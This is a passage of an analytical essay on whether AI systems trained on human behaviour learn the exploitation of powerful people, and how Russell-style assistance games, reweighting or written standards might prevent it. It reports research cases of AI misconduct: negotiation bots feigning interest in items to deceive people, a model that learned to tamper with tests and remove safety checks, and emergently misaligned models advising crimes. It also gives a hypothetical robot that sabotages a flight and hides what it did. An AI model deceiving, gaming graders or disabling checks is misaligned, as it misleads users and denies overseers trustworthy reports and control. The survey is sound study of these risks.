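Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much benefit such methods can lose. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted policy could achieve to the average benefit of the policy the method learns. In the chatbot's first case, savings advice brings 8 points in total and rent advice brings 20, so a system that always gives savings advice has a ratio of 2.5.

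The results depend on β, the reliability of the raters' choices. RLHF can have a distortion of about β even when nothing limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour. With the usual penalty for moving too far, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit, depending on which pairs the raters see. Another method selects the policy that does best in comparisons against its strongest rival. This keeps the distortion to about half of β, the lowest that any method can guarantee from comparisons alone.

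These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit commercial models lose in practice. The loss should be smaller when a conversation reveals what the user needs. If someone mentions being two months behind with the rent, a reward model can learn that rent advice wins in similar conversations, even if it loses overall. A tenant too embarrassed to mention the arrears will still get the advice about savings accounts.

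## What have systems trained on human behaviour picked up?

The traders, landlords and employers in the examples so far were mostly hypothetical, and many of the proofs about them concern worst cases. Experiments on trained systems show what learners have actually picked up from people. The results depend heavily on how the system learned, especially on whether it was also rewarded for winning.

### A cooking game with an easier side

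In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL to test whether a system can learn how generous people are by watching them. They recruited 300 American adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further to get them. The left chef can leave an onion on a bridge for the other, but this takes time, and each chef scores only for their own soups.

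Everyone first played a 60-second round on the easier side. The other chef, which players didn't know was a bot, called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. Sharing varied widely within each group. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players. But the test was whether a learner would pick up the difference in sharing, whatever its cause.

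The researchers trained one reward function on each group's play. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot was worth 1, the function learned from Latino players assigned 0.27 to the other chef having an onion, and the one learned from White players assigned 0.08. When the researchers tried both functions in six new kitchen layouts without further training, the one learned from Latino players favoured sharing more in all six.

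A harder test replaced onions with money. An agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units every few steps and a poorer partner receives 2, while both pay small random expenses. At each step the agent can keep its money or donate one unit. It earns 1 point if it has any money, loses 1 if it has run out, and earns the learned weight (0.27 or 0.08) if the partner has any. The agent scores 2 points less for a step without money than for a step with it. A donation that keeps the partner from running out for one more step is worth making if it raises the agent's chance of running out for a step by less than 13.5 percentage points at a weight of 0.27, or 4 percentage points at 0.08. As expected, the agent with the larger weight donated more often. Agents gave more when they were well off and the partner had run out.

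This transfer depended on the researchers, who hand-picked the features that described the kitchen and told the agent that "other agent has onion" in one task meant "other agent has the resource" in the other. A learner whose features covered only its own pot could not have learned generosity from the same recordings. The researchers also did not check whether Latino and White people differ in the donation task, so the experiment shows that a learned weight can carry over to a new task but not that it is the right weight for that task.

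The experiment is good evidence that a system learns to be more generous when the people it learns from are more generous. That supports the worry if those people are harsh landlords, but counts against it if they are kind ones. But the stakes were very low. Players received $2 however many soups they delivered, so they lost a few seconds and some points by sharing an onion, whereas the trader with the faulty gearbox gives up £400 by being honest.

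### Copying how people negotiate

Researchers have trained systems to imitate human negotiators for about a decade. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of online workers divided books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each worker, and neither could see the other's values. A worker who got everything they valued scored 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

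One system learned only to imitate these conversations. Others also practised against a copy of the imitator to raise their scores, planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue, or did both. The systems then negotiated with people who thought they were talking to another person.

| System | Average score, system to person | Average score when they agreed | Share of negotiations that ended in a deal |
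|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 77% |
| Imitation and practice | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67% |
| Imitation and planning | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72% |
| Imitation, practice and planning | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57% |

The system that only imitated people was too willing to compromise, and people outscored it. The systems trained to pursue a score bargained harder, and some of them learned to deceive by feigning interest in a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession. In one conversation, only the two hats were worth points to the system. It asked for the hats and four books, then accepted the hats alone and scored 10 out of 10.

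Lewis and colleagues attribute the deception to the pursuit of reward. The workers had generally been honest, so the imitator was unlikely to produce a deceptive message. But the harder bargainers still learned a way to mislead people from the human conversations. People who wrote "I agree" were usually about to close the deal, and the systems began opening messages with the phrase before making a new demand.

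People often preferred no deal to giving in to hard bargaining, so the system that both practised and planned scored slightly lower on average than the pure imitator. Its tactics mainly cut the other person's average score, from 5.8 to 4.2.

*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) notes that imitating everyone tends to produce an average negotiator. A developer who wants a better one without using rewards can imitate only successful negotiators. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, using records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and can betray each other by breaking private agreements. The records come from a larger collection that Meta used for CICERO, a 2022 system that combined a language model with strategic planning and played successfully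 against people.

Li and colleagues kept 18,420 turns of conversation from stages where the player went on to gain territory, and trained three language models on them. The property firm filtered its letters in the same way, keeping only those that brought in the rent. The models' messages became more like people's, especially in how often they included rapport-building, compliments and apologies. In the human games, all three were associated with gaining territory.

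The study could not have detected deception, the tactic that matters most here, because it sorted messages into eight categories and none covered deception or threats. A player who writes "I'd never attack you" an hour before attacking is counted as offering reassurance or building rapport. The study therefore shows that models can pick up the manners of successful players, but not whether they also learn to betray other players.

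### How models play against the human record

Researchers can also give language models the games that economists have long given people, and compare the results. The comparison can show whether the finished models are more selfish than people, but not where a behaviour came from, because the models learned from huge amounts of human text and usually from later training too.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, through several such games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, none cooperated at the rate humans do.

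In another game, four players each decide how many of their 20 points to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so contributing raises the group's total but lowers the contributor's own. People start by giving about half and give less as the rounds go on. Eight of eleven models started at about the human level. This counts against the simplest form of the worry, since learning from human text had not made these models start out more selfish than people. But none of the models ended where people do. They seem to have picked up how much people usually give at first, but not how people respond to one another afterwards.

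Some of the cooperation was also shallow. One model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the instructions. A person who valued cooperation would be unlikely to change their mind because it was listed second.

The ultimatum game shows more clearly what the models had learned. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, although this costs them money. In a modified version, anyone who rejects an offer gets 40 points, so a player gains by rejecting anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, the one trained to reason, used 40 points as its cutoff. Another rejected offers only in the modified version, and used the cutoff that people use in the ordinary game. This model seems to have learned a human result without the reasons behind it, which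 is a small-scale version of mistaking a strategy for something more general.

All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the leading commercial models may play differently. Developers train most chatbots to be agreeable, which could make a model generous however generous the people in its training data were.

### Whose lives do people say they would save?

A system can also learn from what people say should happen. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. They tended to favour people of higher social status, for example an executive over a homeless person.

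A system trained to reproduce these answers would learn to value some lives more than others without ever seeing anyone exploit another person. It could favour the interests of the strong even if the respondents weren't powerful themselves. Asking people directly therefore isn't automatically fairer than watching what they do.

Answers to a hypothetical question on a website are weak evidence of how people would drive, or of what they would endorse after thinking about it. A carmaker could also keep status out of the decision by giving the car no information about it. The experiment shows what a system would find in people's answers, but it doesn't show that a working car has learned it.

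### Training on bad conduct

The results so far concern ordinary people, but other researchers have trained models on deliberately bad examples to see how far the bad behaviour spreads. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and it also began to give bad answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told a bored user to try old medicines and suggested that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman.

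After the training, about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned in this way, compared with none before. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that a firm that trains a system on logs of hidden gearbox faults might get one that not only hides faults but also misbehaves in other ways.

The effect of training on bad conduct depends heavily on its context. When Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the users ask for it, for a purpose such as teaching, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. They think the model responds to the apparent intent behind the examples. If so, training on a conversation in which a trader deceives a buyer could have a very different effect from training on one in which the trader shows colleagues how the deception works.

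Training on bad advice has a similar effect to training on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and a developer is less likely to notice it.

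The OpenAI team traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model. The most important one normally appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They propose that the model learned to portray many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice makes it portray the ones who would give such advice.

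To find the kinds of text behind such patterns, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most. They found mainly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, along with fan pages about fictional villains. Many concerned domination or manipulation. This doesn't prove that the models learned the patterns from such pages, but it suggests that a model may learn about exploiters largely from what other people write about them, and deleting the records of powerful people would not remove that writing.

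### How many bad examples does it take?

In the used-car illustration, traders who hide defects supplied between 13% and 40% of the material, depending on how the firm weighted its data. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000 to find what share of bad ones causes broad misalignment. A 25% share was enough for subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code took 75%. The pattern linked to dubious characters was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed the behavioural tests.

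Other papers report problems at lower shares. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found a sharp drop in both safety and technical performance when 10% of the examples were wrong. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a model became more dishonest when 10% of its users were biased. Diluting the bad examples doesn't reliably help. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat reduced misalignment only slightly. The text a model was first trained on doesn't seem to protect it either. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that started out better behaved ended up about as bad as the rest.

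*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) trained models on as few as 36 items from questionnaires that measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in people. The models then behaved more antisocially in unrelated tasks, in ways that resembled people with those traits. So a model can acquire something like a manipulative character from a few dozen statements, without a record of anyone being manipulated.

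Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both very large, and reports that stopping training early usually prevented it. But Vetter and colleagues produced misaligned answers 17–35% of the time in four much smaller models, and Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is enough. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that reported rates vary with the training data, the model and the judge that marks the answers. The damage is often easy to undo. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it by training the model on 120 examples of secure code.

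The biggest reason to doubt the used-car case is that other language models wrote almost all of these bad examples. When Wang and colleagues used flawed code and wrong answers written by people, they found almost no misalignment except in models that had also become incoherent. Vetter and colleagues trained models on the human-written web pages they had found, after tidying them into questions and answers. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When they trained models on new questions and answers that a language model had written from the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with far less incoherence.

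A firm that trains directly on its traders' chats may therefore be at less risk of broad misalignment than the headline results suggest, though the system could still learn to hide faults. The risk might rise if the firm had a language model write new conversations based on those chats. Neither team tested records of people exploiting each other for money, so this is a guess.

### When the reward is for winning

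A system can learn exploitation without anyone demonstrating it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each description, biography or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. This is one round of the filtering loop described earlier, except that the model wrote every message itself.

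In the version below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored in contests against the same model before training.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Gain in percentage points | Harmful messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
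| Sales, misrepresenting the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. More lying didn't always come with more wins. With a simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.4% of its pitches instead of 0.9% but won hardly any more contests. Real people chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that doesn't show that they were responding to the false ones.

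The simulated customers never received the product, so a false claim had no later consequences, just as at the roadside lot. Customers who could return faulty goods or warn others might have taught the models to be honest.

Rewards have made negotiators harsher in other experiments too. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), systems trained by reinforcement learning kept making the same unfair proposals to their partners. Training for reward can also produce ordinary firmness, which a tenant, for example, might want in an assistant. Before training, the models in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) almost never rejected an offer. Afterwards, rejections made up about 14% of their actions in one negotiation task and 20% in another, usually with an explanation or a counter-offer.

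Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the reward can be responsible. They compared two copies of an OpenAI model trained on the same programming tasks, changing only the grader. The copy whose grader missed cheating learned to tamper with the tests about 80% of the time, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never tried. The cheating model also became more willing to deceive users and remove safety checks, but it didn't show the broad malice of the models trained on bad advice.

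Removing dishonest traders from the data would do little to prevent exploitation that a system learns from being rewarded for sales. The firm would have to change the reward, for example by counting a sale only if the buyer is still satisfied three months later. If the system instead learns exploitation purely by imitating traders, it has no sales target to change, so the firm has to choose better demonstrators.

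In practice, human text and reward can both shape a model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for bad advice, some described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. The reward reinforced the bad advice, but the persona probably came from human writing. A commercial sales system trained first on human text and then to increase profit could likewise draw on both, and its behaviour alone wouldn't show how much each contributed.

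### What if the demonstrators had more power?

No study found so far directly varies how much power the demonstrators have. The closest studies vary skill, and their demonstrators are machines. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) found that imitating stronger players helps a system win, up to a point. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) used weak and strong poker programs as demonstrators. Being better at poker doesn't give a player the kind of power over an opponent that a landlord has over a tenant with nowhere else to go.

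A direct test would put the same people in a strong position and a weak one, train a separate system on their behaviour in each, and give both systems the same new task. If the system trained on people in the strong position took more for itself, the difference would come from position, since the people were the same. The test would also need to vary whether the weaker side could refuse or retaliate, because strong players may behave well only when treating others badly would hurt them.

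The cooking game came close to this design. Everyone played on both sides of the kitchen, but Oliveira and colleagues trained their systems only on the first round, when every player had the easier side. They also found that players whom the bot had helped on the harder side shared more when they returned to the easier side, while those it had ignored shared about as much as before. A system trained only on the last round would therefore have inferred different levels of generosity in people who differed mainly in how the bot had treated them a minute earlier.

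## How could a system learn from people without copying the powerful?

Most of the systems in those experiments either imitated people or pursued a reward for winning. A system could instead study what people want and help them get it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of an official who demands bribes for building permits because a low salary won't pay for the children's university education. Russell argues that a machine watching the official won't learn to take bribes, just as criminologists don't become criminals. It will learn that the official badly wants the children to do well, and will look for ways to help that don't harm anyone else.

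Under Russell's three principles, a machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, including which of two whole future lives they would pick after watching both in detail. The machine doesn't adopt these preferences as its own. For example, a robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but it will cook steak for the neighbours if its owner lends it to them.

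Even if the record contains a lot of exploitation, changing how the system acts on what it has learned could undermine the fifth premise.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the idea into a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function, and the robot infers it from what the human does, as in IRL. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

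Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, a person values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49. The person can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Slides from a talk by Russell (Future of Life Institute, 2019) give the totals. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot could then infer only that the person prefers staples, so its best choice would be to make 90 more, bringing the total to $46.92. Making one of each item earns the person two cents less at first, but a robot that treats the choice as a lesson infers that the person likes both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, bringing the total to $51.00.

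Teaching a system helps people who have had to accept bad options. A nurse who has twice signed a lease at £1,300 can tell a negotiating assistant that the rent is too high, and has no reason to mislead it.

The original game assumed a rational human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed that assumption and solved larger versions of the game. In these versions, the human still taught and the robot still treated the human's actions as teaching. Russell's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, reports that a robot that solves the game doesn't leave the human worse off on average. This guarantee depends on the robot's starting beliefs, because no amount of teaching will correct a robot that gives the human's true reward function a probability of zero.

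### Whom does the robot serve?

The basic game has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing aims to later work. This gap matters because a system that serves only one person can deceive others without having copied anyone's tactics. Take the used-car trader who needs £400 for a parent's care and would give up £250 to avoid deceiving anyone. Suppose a system has learned both figures correctly, and the hidden gearbox fault will cost the buyer £900. If the system serves only the trader, hiding the fault is worth 400 − 250 = £150, so it hides the fault. If it gives the buyer's loss equal weight, hiding the fault is worth 150 − 900 = −£750, so it tells the buyer.

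Russell recognises this problem. In one of the book's dialogues, a robot called Robbie finds that its owner, Harriet, has an anniversary dinner at the same time as an important meeting, so it causes a computer fault that delays the plane of the person she is due to meet. Making Harriet legally liable wouldn't be enough, because a loyal robot would hide what it had done. Banning particular acts wouldn't be enough either, because the robot would keep finding lawful ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense. Landlords already use some legal loopholes in this way, but a machine could search for them far more thoroughly than a letting agent has time to.

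Russell therefore wants machines to take everyone's preferences into account, and regards equal weights as a plausible starting point. That would protect the car buyer, but a used-car firm has little reason to buy a sales system that gives the customer's money as much weight as the firm's, unless the law requires it or customers insist on it.

### Malicious and envious preferences

A machine that counts everyone's preferences has to decide how to treat those of people who enjoy harming others. Russell describes a proposal by the economist John Harsanyi to ignore the preferences of those who actively want others to be worse off. The Future of Life Institute slides go further and suggest giving zero weight to pride and envy as well as sadism. Russell wrote in Scientific American that some people are plain evil and "should be neither helped nor emulated".

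This filter would catch rather few of the people the worry is about. Of the three employers who each chose low pay 73% of the time, one was spiteful, one was indifferent to workers, and one was fairly kind but short of money. Setting spite to zero removes the spiteful employer's only reason for low pay, but the indifferent employer still gains 1 point from it. Equal weighting protects the worker from that employer, because fair pay is worth 2 points to the worker. The system would also have to recognise spite before removing it, and with a single worker the three employers behave identically.

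Filtering out envy could work against people with little power. A tenant who resents the landlord's third house may be envious, or may believe the landlord got the money unfairly. A system that mistook that belief for envy would discard a complaint about exploitation, and people with less power more often have reason to make such complaints.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell considers a stricter test, adapted from Immanuel Kant. It rejects any reward function that gives other people's welfare little or no value, because if everyone had such a function, nobody would get much reward. The test would rule out indifference as well as malice, and might avoid the need for a list of forbidden values that reflected one culture. It gives a sensible result for the two traders who share a forecourt, since each gets only their third-best outcome when both hide faults. But the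 landlord with the only flats near the hospital could probably still charge £1,300 even if everyone were indifferent to everyone else.

### What the reply takes for granted

Russell's reply depends on the machine identifying people's preferences well enough. Mistakes about the official may do little damage. If the official really takes bribes out of a love of money, a machine that offers to find university grants will only be less useful than expected. But it is more serious to misjudge the people who pay. If builders always pay without complaint, a machine that interprets payment as consent will find little harm to weigh against the official's gain.

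The machine also has to model each person separately. Russell thinks it could keep a model for each of eight billion people, and notes that Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles. It could start by assuming that a person wants what similar people want, then adjust as it learns more, as when a household robot in Berkeley learns that its owners belong to the Green Party. For someone who leaves few records, such as a tenant who rarely writes to anyone, the machine would rely heavily on its starting assumptions, which are based on people who left more records.

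Finally, somebody has to choose the weights. Even equal weights require a way to compare how much different people gain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists that comparison among the unsolved problems, along with how to deal with evil individuals and with goods that people value because others lack them.

### Knowing people's weaknesses

A detailed model of what someone wants and how they decide can also help others manipulate them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated an app that recommends one of 1,000 new videos to a user each day. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's tastes, and five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. Both kinds of match make the user more likely to watch to the end, but only the first benefits them. A video that suits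 the user's tastes perfectly is worth 10 points to them, and doing something else instead of watching is worth 0.

An app with complete information about its users, optimized for completed views, got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but watching left them about 2.4 points worse off than doing something else. When an app always recommended the video the user would like best, users finished only about 46% of the videos but gained about 3 points.

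Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values, so a system should learn values directly. In their simulation, however, an app that started with knowledge of users' tastes alone did the least damage only at first. It learned their weaknesses from what they watched and moved towards the same loss of 2.4 points. Users did well only when the app had a different goal.

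Chan and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals much better with a correct model of their biases, but the same model could be used to exploit those biases. Suppose many tenants wrongly believe that a landlord can evict them within a week. An adviser's system needs this information to infer why a tenant took out a ruinous loan to pay the rent on time, but a landlord's system could use it to write a more frightening letter.

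### Stating the assumptions

One way to address the third premise, that the learner can't separate strategies from values, is to give it the normative assumptions that it can't learn from behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give some examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is bad; moral values matter more than tastes; and people would want to be free of their unconscious prejudices.

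Such assumptions can change what a learner concludes about the seller who hid ten faults in a row. When the learner started with equal probabilities for its three explanations, it ended with a 72% probability that the seller enjoyed deceit. If it instead starts by assuming that few people enjoy deceit for its own sake, giving that explanation 2% and the other two 49% each, the same ten hidden faults lead it to give enjoyment of deceit 9% and money alone 78%.

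But after the seller has hidden 30 faults, the learner again puts the probability that the seller enjoys deceit above 50%, because it still assumes that a seller who cared only about money would have disclosed a few by mistake. It also needs to assume that experienced sellers rarely make such mistakes. One sensible assumption may therefore do little good until developers have found the others it depends on.

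Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of assumptions would be too complex to write by hand. Developers would have to try some assumptions, see what the system does and correct them, and a powerful system might resist correction before they had finished. Programmers also add assumptions without noticing, for instance when they label data in ways that seem obvious to them. If a property firm's programmers label every late payment "negligent", the system starts with the landlord's opinion of the tenant. Supplying assumptions therefore gives power to whoever writes them, though publishing them would at least let tenants' groups dispute them.

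### Reweighting the data or the people

Developers can deal with over-representation by giving each person, rather than each record, equal weight. In the landlord example, if each large landlord's ten letters count as one, threats of eviction fall from 34% of the total to 5%. A system that picks each response as often as it occurs in the data would then threaten one in 20 late-paying tenants, instead of about one in three.

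To reweight the letters so that each landlord counts equally, the developer has to know who wrote each one, which may mean identifying people in data that is anonymous for good reason. Reweighting also can't add views that nobody recorded. The letters still come only from landlords, and somebody has to decide whether to include tenants' views too. Reweighting also doesn't help when everyone in a certain position behaves the same way. If every landlord near a hospital charges as much as nurses can pay, counting landlords equally won't change what the system learns.

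Welfare weights can address the premise about pooling, but they too depend on who chooses them. One American administration introduced income weights and the next withdrew them. Weights can also shift in ways few people would notice. The Future of Life Institute slides cite a result by Critch, Russell and Desai about people who share a machine but disagree about the future. If the machine's plan is efficient by each person's own expectations, the plan gives more weight to those whose predictions come true.

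Suppose a system starts by giving equal weight to the preferences of a landlord and a tenant. The landlord thinks a rise in market rents is 80% likely, and the tenant thinks it is 40% likely. Once rents rise, the landlord's preferences count twice as much as the tenant's. Both would have agreed to this in advance, because each expected to be right more often. But a landlord who can pay for market forecasts will probably be right more often than the tenant.

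### Changing the conditions

A learner can also learn more about the third premise by watching how people respond when their incentives change. Suppose a council offers hospital landlords a monthly payment for cutting the rent from £1,300 to £1,000. Each landlord loses £300 in rent and each nurse gains £300. If λ is again how much a person values other people's gains relative to their own, the learner can work out a landlord's λ from the smallest payment they will accept.

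| Landlord | λ | Smallest acceptable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly kind | 0.5 | £150 |
| Indifferent | 0 | £300 |
| Spiteful | −0.5 | £450 |

Years of leases at £1,300 could not have shown this. But the council has to pay for the experiment, and a kind landlord who guesses its purpose may hold out for £300. Offering landlords different amounts at random, with no haggling, would make that less likely. The records would also need to cover more than one kind of counterpart, because even unlimited data from a fixed pairing can leave a learner uncertain.

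Experiments of this kind are easier to run on people with little power. Warehouse managers can change workers' bonuses without asking them, whereas a landlord can ignore the council's letter. The results can also be used to hold down pay, because an experiment that shows how much workers mind a dangerous task also shows how little the firm can pay before they leave.

Russell expects assistive machines to learn more gently, by asking questions and making trial runs to see whether people like the result. This gives people a chance to refuse, as long as the machine works for them and not their employer.

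### Asking people why

People's statements can correct what their behaviour seems to show. Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment that compared clicks with people's own ratings. Some clicks came from users who couldn't find what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the service worse.

Complaints are especially useful evidence about people who had no good options. Russell remarks that books, films and broadcasts mostly concern "people doing things (and other people being upset about it)". The nurse's lease records an agreement to pay £1,300, but the nurse may call that rent extortionate in a letter to a local newspaper. The norms people enforce are evidence too. If neighbours boycott a trader who hid a fault, they give up something to punish conduct they reject. The trader's efforts to hide the fault suggest that the trader expected them to object.

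People's reasons can also help a learner separate means from ends. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a system should infer values from other values as well as from actions. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably doesn't find being vaccinated rewarding, but wants to avoid flu. The proposal calculates the value of an outcome o as

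V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The impact is the difference that o makes to how well things are likely to turn out with respect to x, according to the person's own beliefs.

For the trader with the sick parent, hiding a fault has an r of −£250 and an impact of £400 through the parent's care, for a total of £150. If the council began paying for most of that care, the impact could fall below £250, and the trader would start telling buyers about faults. A learner that had stored only the total would not predict this change. The formula alone can't separate the two parts, since an r of zero and an impact of £150 give the same total, so the learner still has to ask what the money is for or find out some other way.

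What people say about their values can also be biased. Dishonest traders will say they value honesty, and large landlords can hire people to argue their case. Russell suggests that machines treat what people say as moves in a game, which may be truthful or not depending on the speaker's incentives. People who are used to deprivation may also report being content, as the widows near Calcutta did. Giving people time and information before they answer can help, but whoever runs the discussion chooses the information and the questions. Norms have a similar weakness, because powerful people often influence which ones the police and courts enforce.

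### Are preferences the right target?

Some researchers think the problem is treating preferences as the thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumption that a system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options leaves out. Combining preferences also gives people a motive to misreport them. If a system sets a building's heating to the average of what the owner and a tenant request, and the owner wants 17 degrees and the tenant 21, honest requests produce 19. An owner who understands the rule can ask for 13 instead, which brings the average down to 17.

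Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that everyone affected by a system negotiate and agree on a standard for it to meet, suited to its social role. A standard for AI assistants used by letting agents might forbid them to threaten an eviction that the landlord can't lawfully carry out, however common such threats are in the record. Developers could then ask raters whether a letter misleads the tenant, rather than which letter they prefer. This addresses the premises about pooling and acting on what the system has learned.

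Preferences, in the broad sense, already include a tenant's wish not to be deceived, as someone who shares Russell's view could point out. But a theory of preferences doesn't determine which ones deserve to count, which is why Russell needed a separate filter for malice. The more serious objection to negotiated standards is that one side can win the negotiation. Landlords' associations can send lawyers, and tenants with nowhere else to live may accept a poor standard for the same reason the nurse signed the lease. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour approaches that look for principles people could reasonably agree on despite their differences, but someone must then judge what counts as reasonable.

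Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to institutions. A system that does exactly what a letting agency wants can still harm tenants if the agency's goals conflict with theirs, so the agency needs to change as well as the system. They also object that preference data mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others.

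As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. In principle, the model could also represent the first trader's dislike of deceit, which never showed in the sales logs. The researchers acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

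Someone still has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their constraints to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without determining what they say. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a model has to classify a poor tenant's wish for an expensive phone as either a passing fad or part of belonging among friends, and a well-off designer may get that wrong.

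### Principles written in advance

Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, not to establish which moral theory is true. Under a well-known test from the philosopher John Rawls, rules are fair if people would choose them without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the landlord or the nurse would have good reason to limit what the landlord can charge. But people can't forget who they are, so someone has to work out what they would choose.

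Developers already write principles for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A written rule can forbid a sales system from hiding faults even if most successful traders in its data hid them, which again addresses the fifth premise.

How well this works depends on how training uses the rule. Gabriel notes that rights are meant to limit what anyone may do, even for the general good, and that these limits may be hard to guarantee in a system that learns by maximising a score. If training treats deceiving a buyer as a £250 cost, the system will deceive buyers whenever it can gain more than £250 by doing so, as the first trader did.

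Written principles can also be too vague to settle new cases. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that bans minority users for reclaiming slurs, presumably because the rule doesn't specify what it is meant to protect. Developers then have to keep patching the text. A longer constitution that gives reasons could reduce this problem, but the developer would still write those reasons.

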